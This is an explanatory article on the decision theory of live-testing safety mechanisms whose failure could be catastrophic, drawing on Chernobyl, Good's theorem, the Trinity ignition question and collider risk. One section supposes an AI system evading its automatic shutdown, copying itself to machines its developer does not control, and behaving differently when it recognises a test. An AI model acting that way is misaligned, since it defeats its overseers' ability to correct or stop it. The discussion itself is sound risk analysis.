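# Whether to test a safety mechanism when its failure could be catastrophic

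## What is being decided when a safety mechanism is tested?

A safety mechanism is a device, procedure or design feature that exists to prevent or limit a disaster, such as the emergency cooling of a nuclear reactor or an automatic shutdown. The usual way to find out whether one works is to test it, and people rarely object to a test like pressing the button on a smoke alarm, which endangers no one. A live test, however, is realistic enough that if the mechanism fails, the harm it should prevent can actually happen. If that harm is a catastrophe, a loss so large and lasting that those who suffer it cannot recover and try again, the test may be a bad idea even if it costs almost nothing to run. Whether to run it is partly a question for engineers and partly one for decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. The question also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence.

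### The Chernobyl test of April 1986

The explosion at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 happened during a test of a safety mechanism. According to Chornobyl NPP (2015), the plant's own organisation, the mechanism was meant for an emergency in which a large coolant pipe bursts and the plant loses all its electricity at the same time. Pumps must then keep water flowing to the core, but the diesel generators that power them need time to start. heise online's *40 years ago, the Chernobyl reactor exploded* (2026) puts the gap at about a minute. The designers meant to cover this gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off, so that its generator still produces current as it slows down. Engineers call this the rundown, and the test was to show whether the current would hold up for long enough.

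(Accounts differ on which pumps needed the help. The trade magazine Nuclear News pointed out that the main circulation pumps already had flywheels to keep them turning, and suggested that early reports had misread the plan. The Soviet design requirements speak of the feedwater pumps in the emergency cooling system.)

The Chernobyl test looked routine, since Unit 4 was going down for maintenance anyway and engineers had already tried the rundown in 1982, 1984 and 1985. The voltage had dropped too fast in those attempts, and this time they had a new regulator to try. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The site and accident sequence* says that people regarded the test as a matter for the non-nuclear side of the plant, and that the test team and the reactor staff did not coordinate properly. The first Soviet account, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident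 at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), says that the officer in charge was an electrical engineer with no expertise in reactors, and that the safety section of his programme was a formality. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International defends the operators, saying that the section looked blank because the crew had already carried out the safety measures.

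The test then departed from its plan, which called for a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. The grid controller in Kiev wanted the electricity and held the unit at half power until late in the evening. When the crew resumed the reduction, power fell to about 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core and was slowing the reaction, so the crew had pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate. The rods still in the core were equivalent to about six to eight fully inserted rods, and the rules required a shutdown at 15.

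This was a dangerous state for a Soviet RBMK reactor. More steam in its core speeds up the reaction, which makes more steam. Other effects outweigh this feedback at normal power, but not at low power. With all eight main pumps running, the water was also entering the core close to boiling, so a small rise in power could make enough steam to raise the power further.

At 01:23:04 the crew cut the steam to the turbine. Thirty-six seconds later an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within three seconds alarms showed the power rising out of control, and within ten seconds the fuel channels were rupturing.

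In 1986, Soviet experts told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the prime cause of the Chernobyl accident was an improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and the agency's advisory group found that plausible. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, retracted much of that account. Some of the rules the staff were said to have broken had never existed. For instance, nothing prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had also authorised the disconnection of the emergency cooling. The more important change concerned the shutdown rods. Each had a length of graphite beneath its neutron-absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rod began to descend, graphite replaced this water, which absorbs neutrons, at the bottom of the core. For the first few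 seconds, the emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor. The group calls this "probably a decisive contributory factor" but does not claim to know for certain what started the power surge. It also does not clear the crew of blame, because they changed the test conditions on the spot when they could not reach the planned power.

Sources still disagree about the role of the rundown itself. INSAG-7 says that the slowing pumps reduced the flow of water, which made more steam, and that this was at least part of the cause. A critic in Nuclear Engineering International answers that the flow fell by only about 10 per cent and that the automatic regulator coped. A Soviet commission's reading of the plant's data supports the critic. Its report, which the IAEA printed as an annex, found no rise in power until someone pressed the button.

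If that is right, the mechanism that failed was not the one the crew meant to test. The planners had considered what would happen if the rundown did not work. As Nuclear Engineering International describes the procedure, four of the eight main pumps drew their power from elsewhere and would have kept running. Nobody had made a similar provision for the emergency shutdown, because everybody was counting on it. In effect, the crew also tested the shutdown that night without knowing it. They had disabled the automatic trip that should have stopped the reactor along with the turbine, but even that trip would probably not have saved them. It worked through the same rods, and INSAG-7 remarks that it might well have destroyed the reactor half a minute sooner. So the danger of a test depends on the condition it puts the whole system in, including the parts that nobody thinks are being tested.

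### What "cheap" can mean

People who call a test cheap usually mean that it costs little to run in staff time, equipment and lost production. At Chernobyl that cost was small because the reactor was about to shut down anyway.

The harm if the test goes wrong may be unrelated to the cost of running it. In this case, the harm was a destroyed reactor, 31 deaths that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes to the firefighters' radiation doses, and the evacuation of everyone within 30 kilometres.

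A test can also cause harm later if people act on a misleading result, and the delay makes this harm easy to overlook. Suppose the voltage had held that night and the reactor had survived. The rundown would have passed its test, but at 200 megawatts and with every pipe intact. That would not have shown whether the same arrangement could cool a reactor with a burst pipe, and operators who took it as proof would have been relying on a mechanism they did not understand. A test that could not hurt anyone on the day can therefore still lead to a catastrophe if it persuades people to depend on something faulty. A badly arranged test can also fail a sound mechanism and lead its owners to discard it.

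A gentler test can do less harm, but it is usually a worse guide to how the mechanism will behave when it is needed.

### The options

Someone responsible for a mechanism of uncertain quality can do one of four things.

- Rely on it untested. Unit 4 did exactly this with the rundown. It went into operation in December 1983, although the commission thought that the rundown test belonged in the checks before start-up. Refusing a dangerous test is no protection if one goes on depending on the mechanism regardless.
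- Test it and then decide. The deciding is where the benefit comes from (decision theorists call it the value of information: how much better one expects to choose after learning something than before). In 1983, experiments at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania brought the fault in the shutdown rods to light. The chief designer told the other plants and announced a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, and then nobody imposed it. INSAG-7 reports an apparently widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise.
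- Shelve it, which means neither testing it nor relying on it. In practice one gives up the activity that needed the mechanism, or protects it by other means. Carrying on with no protection at all does not count as shelving.
- Wait, and study it further. The Chernobyl crew had this option when they could not get the power back up. INSAG-7 holds that staff who find a test procedure unworkable should stop, and resume only after a planned review of any changes. Waiting has a price as well. The maintenance slot would have passed, and if the unit had then gone back into service with the question open, it would have been relying on an unproven rundown again.

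The options are easy to confuse because deciding whether to run the test also means deciding what to do without it. "Don't run the test" might mean relying on the mechanism untested, shelving it, or waiting, and these have very different consequences.

### How real the test is

Tests also differ in how much of the real situation they include. Some are done on paper or in simulation, where people work through the design or run a computer model of it. These tests can't hurt anyone, and they can be very effective. INSAG-7 judges that an independent safety review would "surely" have exposed the deficiencies of the Chernobyl design. But a model contains only what its makers put in. When western analysts first tried to reproduce the accident from the Soviet data, some could not get the power to rise as sharply as the Soviet scientists had reported, and their search for what was missing led them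 to the control rods. A model's results can also be imprecise. The Soviet commission cites a calculation in which a 20 per cent variation in the assumed starting distribution of power could make the surge grow by either 400 or 1,000 megawatts per second, and bring either 5 or 40 fuel assemblies to the point of destruction.

A scaled-down test uses real hardware in a smaller, weaker or partial version of the situation, so it may leave out the condition that causes the failure. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which is about artificial superintelligence but argues largely from older engineering, gives the example of Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost in 1993 just before it reached Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine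 restarted. A test in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced that buildup.

A smaller test is not always safer, either. The Chernobyl test ran at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. The commission found that low power was the most dangerous condition for this reactor, and that the design documents had never analysed it. It thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but wanted further studies before saying so firmly.

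That leaves the live test. It gives the best evidence, because it leaves least out, and it is dangerous for the same reason.

### Expected value, probability and irreversibility

The standard way to compare the options is to calculate the expected value of each one by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 then counts as much as a certain loss of 10. The actual loss would be either 1,000 or nothing, but the figure of 10 lets us weigh the risk against other things, such as a sure gain of 1. Expected value also explains why "it will almost certainly work" may not be enough, since a small chance of failure can outweigh everything else if the loss is large enough.

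The probabilities here are degrees of belief. In April 1986, the shape of the shutdown rods and the state of the reactor determined whether inserting the rods would stop the reaction or drive it up. The operators would have thought a successful shutdown almost certain, and the commission's report argues that they had every right to expect one. A designer who had taken the Ignalina results seriously should have thought it much less likely, because they had different evidence about the same rods. A probability in this sense can be well or badly founded, and new evidence can change it without anyone touching the machine. A test can therefore be worth running because it improves the belief, even though it does nothing to improve the mechanism.

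Irreversibility means that there is no way back to where one started. The *Irretrievability* essay gives the example of Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in November 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

A loss that is irreversible for some people may still leave others able to learn from it. NASA lost Viking 1 for good but could build other probes. Chernobyl was irreversible for the people it killed and for Unit 4, but the Soviet nuclear industry survived to redesign the control rods, add fixed absorbers to its other RBMK reactors and speed up their shutdown systems. After a catastrophe in the strict sense, nobody is left who can learn from it. An expected value calculation can account for this by including a very large loss,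 though some people think that losses of this kind call for a different decision rule.

### An automatic shutdown for an AI system

Suppose a developer has an AI system capable enough to do great damage if it acted against its instructions. The developer fits an automatic shutdown, using software that monitors the system's behavior and cuts off its computing power and network access if that behavior goes beyond a set limit.

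There are good reasons to test the shutdown. The developer will probably trust the system with more because the shutdown exists, so a hidden fault in it would be worse than knowingly having no shutdown. As at Chernobyl, the fault might also appear only in an unusual state that no one had examined.

The developer could test the shutdown by triggering it by hand while the system does something harmless. That would show that the switch is connected, but not much about whether it would stop a system trying to get round it. To learn that, someone has to let a capable system really try. If the shutdown then fails, the system may have copied itself to machines the developer does not control, and the developer can no longer rely on the shutdown to correct the error. Whether such a failure would rule out any second attempt is in dispute. A pass could also mislead, if the system recognised the test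 and behaved differently because of it. The developer could try the shutdown on a weaker system first, at much less risk, but would then have to judge how far the result applies to the stronger one.

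## When does expected value favour running the test?

Testing a shutdown live can raise or lower expected value, because the result is useful but the test itself is hazardous. If the shutdown doesn't work, the developer would rather know, and if it does, the developer can rely on it with more confidence. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value, and may raise it. But a live test isn't free in this sense, even if it costs almost nothing to run, because its hazard also has to be included in the calculation.

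### Good's theorem

Good published his proof in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on more of the evidence. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s, which a journal published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931.

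To illustrate the proof, suppose a mechanism has a 99 per cent chance of working. Relying on it gains 1 if it works and loses 1,000 if it doesn't, while shelving it is worth 0. Suppose also that a test does no harm, uses no resources, passes every sound mechanism and catches 95 per cent of faulty ones. Each cell below shows the probability of a test result multiplied by the expected value of a choice given that result.

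| | Test passed | Test failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 0.49 | −9.50 | −9.01 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who decides without the test has to pick a whole row, and the better row is worth 0. Someone who tests first can pick the better cell in each column: rely after a pass, shelve after a failure. That is worth 0.49. Picking column by column can never do worse than picking a row, because one could always pick the same row in both columns. If V(a, e) is the entry for choice a and result e, then

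Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e)

and this inequality is the core of Good's proof. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts it in words: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The difference between the two sides, 0.49 here, is the value of the information.

A test's information is worth nothing when the same choice is best whatever the result. If the test caught only 80 per cent of faults, relying on the mechanism after a pass would have an expected value of −1.01, so the owner would shelve it either way. Doctors can likewise treat a patient without testing, neither treat nor test, or test first. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* advises against testing when the patient is so likely to have tuberculosis that the doctor would start treatment even after a negative result.

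### Why a live test is not free

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that a "free" observation must have no costs of any kind, including time and lost opportunities. It must also have no effect on anything that determines how well the available choices turn out, though it may change what the decision maker believes about those things.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates the condition with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, and Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The test gave him excellent evidence but used up the match.

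Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, suggests that Good's reasoning covers an experiment only if running it without learning the result makes no difference to the value of the options. Pruss gives the example of a bet, available tomorrow, that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel in it. Starting the engine to read the gauge burns some of the fuel, so the experiment makes the bet slightly worse. Costello's experiment also fails the condition, because it ruins a match that works. A live test fails it too, because a crew that threw away the readings would still have taken the whole risk that a faulty mechanism causes a catastrophe.

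This is a recognised limit of the theorem. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists "act-state independence" among the theorem's requirements, meaning that one's actions must not change how likely each state of the world is, and notes that without it extra information can lower expected utility. The theorem can also fail when the knowledge itself does harm. Schwarz imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is, which would spoil the novel.

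Good's reasoning still applies to the part of a live test that only gathers information. One can count the chance of a catastrophe during the test as an expected loss and weigh it against the value of the result to those who survive to use it.

### A model of the choice

Let p be the probability that the mechanism works, B the benefit of relying on one that works, and L the loss in a catastrophe. Relying on the mechanism untested is then worth

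pB − (1 − p)L

since a working mechanism brings the benefit and a faulty one brings the catastrophe. Shelving is worth 0, so B and L measure how much better or worse things go than they would without the mechanism and the activity it makes possible.

Testing needs three more numbers. The running cost is c. The test hazard, q, is the probability that the test causes the catastrophe, given that the mechanism is faulty. The detection power, d, is the probability that the test reveals the fault, given that the mechanism is faulty and the test causes no catastrophe. If a sound mechanism always passes, testing is worth

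−c − (1 − p)qL + max[0, pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − d)L]

The owner pays the cost c of running the test whatever happens. The next term, (1 − p)qL, is the expected loss from the test itself, which occurs only if the mechanism is faulty and the test turns the fault into a disaster. This term does not depend on what anyone does with the result.

The last term is the value of the decision after the test. If the test reveals a fault, the owner shelves the mechanism, which adds 0. If the mechanism passes, the owner can shelve it for 0 or rely on it, and "max" means taking whichever is better. Relying on it brings the benefit when the mechanism is sound, worth pB, minus the loss from faulty mechanisms that pass the test. That loss requires the mechanism to be faulty (1 − p), the test not to set off the catastrophe (1 − q), and the test to miss the fault (1 − d). These figures already include the probability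 of a pass, so it should not be multiplied in again.

Bridge engineers use a similar calculation. To find out whether an old bridge can carry more than its design calculations suggest, they sometimes put a heavy load on it and measure how it responds. A heavier load gives them more information but is more likely to do irreversible damage. *A decision theoretic approach towards planning of proof load tests* (Kapoor, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) adds up the cost of the test, the expected cost of the bridge failing during it, and the expected cost of a later failure if the bridge survives. The paper applies this to an imaginary bridge 85 years into a 100-year life. It assumes that the test costs 0.1 per cent of the price of the bridge and that a collapse costs the full price. A collapse would therefore cost a thousand times as much as the test, but the owner could make good the loss by building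 another bridge.

### The base case

Illustrative values for a catastrophe are p = 0.99, B = 1, L = 1,000, c = 0.001, q = 0.01 and d = 0.95. They describe a mechanism that very probably works, a loss a thousand times the benefit, and a test that takes very few resources to run, is fairly safe and is good at finding faults.

Relying on the mechanism untested has an expected value of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. Although the mechanism has a 99 per cent chance of working, the potential loss is so large that shelving it is better. Untested reliance would beat shelving only if the chance of a fault were below 1 in 1,001.

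Running the test reduces expected value by 0.001, and its hazard reduces it by a further 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1. Relying on the mechanism after a pass is worth 0.99 − 0.495 = 0.495, so testing is worth 0.495 − 0.101 = 0.394. That is better than shelving the mechanism, which is worth 0, and far better than relying on it untested. Most of the remaining danger comes from relying on a faulty mechanism that passed, which has an expected loss of 0.495, about five times the expected loss from the test itself.

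If the test hazard rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the expected loss from the test becomes 1, which is more than the 0.99 that the mechanism can be expected to bring even if every fault is detected. Testing is then worth −0.461, so shelving is better. Even with a perfect detector (d = 1), the test would lose 0.011. With d at 0.95, testing stops being worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.051.

If q is again 0.01 but detection power falls to 0.80, the test is not worth running, for a different reason. The expected loss from undetected faults rises to 1.98, twice the benefit, so the owner should shelve the mechanism even if it passes. Because the result can't change the decision, running the test only adds its hazard and its running cost, a total loss of 0.101. The test is worth running only if detection power is above about 0.91. In *Test accuracy requirements for optimal decision-making in management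 of post-tensioned concrete bridges*, Zorzi (2025) works out the corresponding accuracy requirement for bridge inspections, where the value of a test's information has to exceed its cost.

| | Rely untested | Test | Test, if it cost nothing to run | Shelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | −9.010 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0 |
| q = 0.10 | −9.010 | −0.461 | −0.460 | 0 |
| d = 0.80 | −9.010 | −0.101 | −0.100 | 0 |
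| q = 1 | −9.010 | −9.011 | −9.010 | 0 |

Making the test free would improve its value by 0.001, which doesn't change the best choice in any of these cases. In the base case, the running cost could rise almost 400-fold before shelving became better. A low running cost is therefore a weak argument for running the test, because the running cost is the smallest number in the calculation.

In the last row, a faulty mechanism is certain to cause the catastrophe during the test. Any mechanism that survives is sound, so the owner can rely on it afterwards, but a fault is revealed only by the catastrophe the test was meant to prevent. With q = 1 the formula reduces to −c + pB − (1 − p)L, which is the value of relying on the mechanism untested minus the running cost. This could happen with an automatic shutdown if the only realistic test were to give the AI system full access to the outside world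 and see whether the shutdown worked.

The value of a test also depends on how likely a fault seems beforehand. With the other base-case values unchanged, testing is the best of the three choices when the chance of a fault is between about 1 in 940,000 and 1 in 61. Below that range, the test isn't worth even its tiny running cost, and the owner should rely on the mechanism straight away. Above it, shelving is better. Greater doubt about a mechanism is therefore not always a stronger reason to test it, though people commonly feel that it is. With a 2 per cent chance of a fault, the test is twice as dangerous as in the base case and a pass no longer justifies reliance, so the test loses 0.201.

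All of this assumes that the owner responds sensibly to the result. Skyrms points out that Good's proof likewise assumes that the decision maker expects to learn from the evidence correctly and then choose the best option. The Ignalina experiments were worth little to the Soviet nuclear industry because it did not act on them. People may also have committed to a decision in advance. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which studies decisions by people who can't settle on a single probability, finds that free information can have negative value for someone who has to act on it. The same can happen in this model if a developer has promised to deploy after any pass. With d = 0.80, that promise increases the loss from 0.101 to 1.091.

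### The case for testing first

The best argument for cheap tests starts from what would happen without them. Suppose the owner is going to rely on the mechanism anyway, as the operators of Unit 4 did with the rundown. The relevant comparison is then between testing and untested reliance. If one subtracts the second value from the first, and assumes that the owner relies on the mechanism after a pass, the benefit pB cancels out and this is left:

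(1 − p)(1 − q)dL − c

The first part is the expected loss from faults that the test would catch without causing a catastrophe. If it is larger than the running cost, testing is better than untested reliance. In the base case it is 9.405 against a running cost of 0.001. (If the owner would do better to shelve the mechanism even after a pass, the advantage of testing is larger still.)

This holds for almost any test hazard below 1. If a test had a 90 per cent chance of turning a fault into a catastrophe and only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault otherwise, the first part of the expression would be 0.1, still a hundred times the running cost. Testing is still worthwhile because a faulty mechanism would cause the catastrophe anyway once people relied on it. The test may bring the disaster forward, but it also gives them some chance of avoiding it.

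The running cost matters little here because the possible loss is a million times larger. In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2013) studies a general model of gathering evidence before deciding whether a claim is true, and finds that it is best to collect only a little unless the potential loss is very large relative to the cost of collecting. The loss here is that large, so someone who means to rely on the mechanism has good reason to test it thoroughly.

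However, the argument shows only that testing is better than relying on the mechanism untested. With q = 0.10, testing is worth −0.461, which is much better than −9.01 for untested reliance but still worse than doing neither. "We would have deployed it anyway" is a good argument for a dangerous test only if the developer cannot shelve the system. If the developer could shelve it but doesn't want to, the argument makes the test look good by comparing it with a reckless option.

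### What the model leaves out

The assumption that a sound mechanism always passes is too generous, since real tests give false alarms. Medical versions of the calculation allow for this. The formula in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* has a separate term for each combination of a sick or healthy patient with a positive or negative result. In the base case, if sound mechanisms failed the test 5 per cent of the time, the owner would discard some of them and the value of testing would fall from 0.394 to about 0.34. The false alarm rate would have to reach about 40 per cent before shelving became better than testing. False alarms do more harm when people discard a sound mechanism and then carry on without protection, a choice the model doesn't include.

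The model also gives no credit for knowledge that helps with later decisions. A developer might plan to fit the same shutdown to ten more systems, or might learn from a failed test how to build a better one. If such knowledge were worth a little more than 0.101, it would justify even the test with d = 0.80. This benefit is real but easy to exaggerate, because people learn something from almost any test, and by Good's reasoning the knowledge has value only if it could change a later choice. In the base case, being able to repair a mechanism that fails its test would add less than 0.01, even if the repair were free and perfect, because the test so rarely finds a fault.

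A more serious simplification is the assumption that relying on a faulty mechanism always ends in catastrophe. Many safety mechanisms stand idle for years and may never face the emergency they were built for. Suppose that a faulty one has only a 1 per cent chance of ever causing the catastrophe in use, and brings no benefit in the meantime. Relying on the mechanism untested is then worth 0.89 and testing it first is worth 0.884, so testing no longer has the higher expected value. A live test creates the emergency on purpose, which can be more dangerous than waiting for one that will probably never come.

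Nuclear engineers have faced this problem in routine safety tests. Reactor operators regularly test standby equipment such as emergency diesel generators, because otherwise they would not discover a fault until an accident. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compares the risk that such tests detect with the risk they cause. Testing can wear out the equipment or disturb the plant badly enough to require an emergency shutdown.

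A disturbance of this kind can happen even when the equipment under test is sound, but the model assumes that testing is hazardous only if the mechanism is faulty. This assumption matters because, in the base case, a sound mechanism is 99 times as likely as a faulty one. If the test also had a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing the catastrophe with a sound mechanism, testing would have no advantage over shelving. At about 1 in 105, testing would be no better than relying on the mechanism untested. The Chernobyl test may have been an example of a disturbance with sound equipment, if the Soviet commission was right about the rundown.

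The model also covers only a single test, but equipment can develop faults after passing. More frequent tests find those faults sooner but cause more wear and create more chances for an accident. In an NRC example from one plant, analysts compared intervals from one week to six months for testing the valves that close off a reactor's main steam lines. Risk was lowest with a test about every two months, and slightly longer intervals were almost as good.

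## How can the chance of an unprecedented disaster be estimated?

The value of a live test depends heavily on the test hazard, q, which is an input to the model. For a routine test, engineers can look up how often similar tests have gone wrong. Nobody has such records for a disaster that has never happened, and nobody could ever have them for one that would kill everyone. Physicists have had to judge such risks without records, most famously for the first nuclear explosion and for two large particle colliders. In both cases, they relied on theory and observations of stars.

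### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If the bomb started this reaction, and heat from the reaction set off the next layer of air, it might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about this possibility. Hans Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei were likely to get close enough to react. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding this "just incredibly unlikely".

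The full calculation, described in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), compares the rate at which nuclear reactions add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air loses it. The air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain is greater than the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two over a range of temperatures in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. They also tried a more pessimistic assumption that ignored how strongly slow nuclei repel each other. The losses were always greater than the gains. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres,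 far larger than any then under consideration, could produce such temperatures. Even then, a further effect would remove more energy from the air.

Bethe (1946) gave the public another argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite air or water. The air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain plenty of the elements found in air and water. If these reacted readily at such temperatures, stars would have used them up or would burn much more fiercely than they do. Stars can sustain slow reactions because they are so big that heat takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot air loses its heat almost at once. Bethe regarded this argument only as supporting evidence, since estimates of the temperature inside a star also come from theory.

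The Los Alamos report ends by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable", because its argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. It also allows a remote chance that air might burn in some less simple way than those it considered. The report dates from 1946, after the first explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, although Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, tells the story as if the physicists had written this and then exploded the first bomb anyway. Still, the same evidence was missing in 1945, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody could rule out ignition completely without measured reaction rates. Measurements from an accelerator at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

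The one probability that people quote from this episode is very doubtful. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton. According to her article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. (Horgan mistakenly gives the figure as one in three million.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that could have produced such a number. He asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, and Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

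Bethe had also written in the 1970s that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because as far as he knew Compton never corrected her. If Compton did make the remark, it is evidence of how much risk he would accept for the sake of the bomb, but not of how likely the air was to ignite. Bethe's wording also became firmer over the years. Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but in 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. The two phrases are nearly interchangeable in conversation, but an expected value calculation needs a number for "extremely unlikely".

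### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States smashes gold nuclei together. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons at still higher energies. Critics feared that these machines might destroy the earth. One fear was that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, growing until it consumed the planet. Another fear was that the vacuum of our universe might not be in its lowest possible energy state, so that a violent enough collision could start a bubble of "true vacuum" expanding at the speed of light. With the LHC, people worried mostly about small black holes.

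The main empirical evidence against a collider disaster comes from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can supply, and the Moon has survived.

The comparison isn't exact, because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it makes flies off at high speed and may pass through matter without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave something much slower. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets made there, and new stars would absorb them and blow up. From the number of stellar explosions that astronomers see, they calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. In a separate review,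 Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to bound the risk. Their revised bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

Kent objected that these bounds looked reassuring only because nobody had multiplied them by the size of the loss. With a world population of 6 billion, a probability of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. He thought it clear that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. For the expected number of deaths to be well below one, the probability would have to be well below 1.6 in 10 billion. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether a bound is low enough without a step like this.

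The first version of the review by Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent's criticism, and Kent later guessed at how the mistake came about. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the review's most pessimistic assumptions cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would be expected to have made about one in the Moon's whole history, and there would be about a 37 per cent chance that they had made none. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but not a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

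A bound is the highest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent argued only that someone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were as high as the bound. Physicists had separate theoretical reasons to doubt that stable, negatively charged strangelets exist. The revised review treated those reasons as sufficient, but Kent didn't assess them.

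### Why our own survival is weak evidence

The earth has also survived billions of years of cosmic rays, and it is tempting to count that as further evidence of safety. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the mistake in this, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. Imagine two universes that each start with a million inhabited planets. Cosmic rays are harmless in one of them, and all the planets survive. In the other, cosmic rays destroy every planet but one. Everyone left alive in either universe will find that their own planet has survived, so that observation can't tell them which universe they are in. (Philosophers disagree about whether one's mere existence is still some evidence for the safer universe, since far more people live there.)

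One way around this problem is to look at things whose destruction would not have killed us. If strangelets destroyed distant stars, we would still be here to see the explosions, so those stars are much better evidence about the risk than the earth is.

The risk of vacuum decay can't be estimated by looking for destroyed stars. The bubble would travel at the speed of light, so it would reach us as soon as we could see a star it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the earth's formation instead. If disasters of this kind were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed fairly late. The date is evidence because we could have found ourselves on an early planet, whereas our survival is not, because only survivors can observe anything. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

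The same caution applies to the bomb. Wiescher and Langanke write that the Soviet Union's 50-megaton explosion in 1961 showed experimentally that bombs had not reached the conditions for igniting the atmosphere. But if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to observe it. The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence. If nitrogen reacted easily enough to be dangerous, the experimenters would have seen it in the accelerator and survived to report it.

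### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this gap in the argument for its safety. Ord and colleagues take it as an example of a general problem. When experts calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, they have calculated it on the assumption that their argument is sound. They may have made a mistake. The full probability is

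P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

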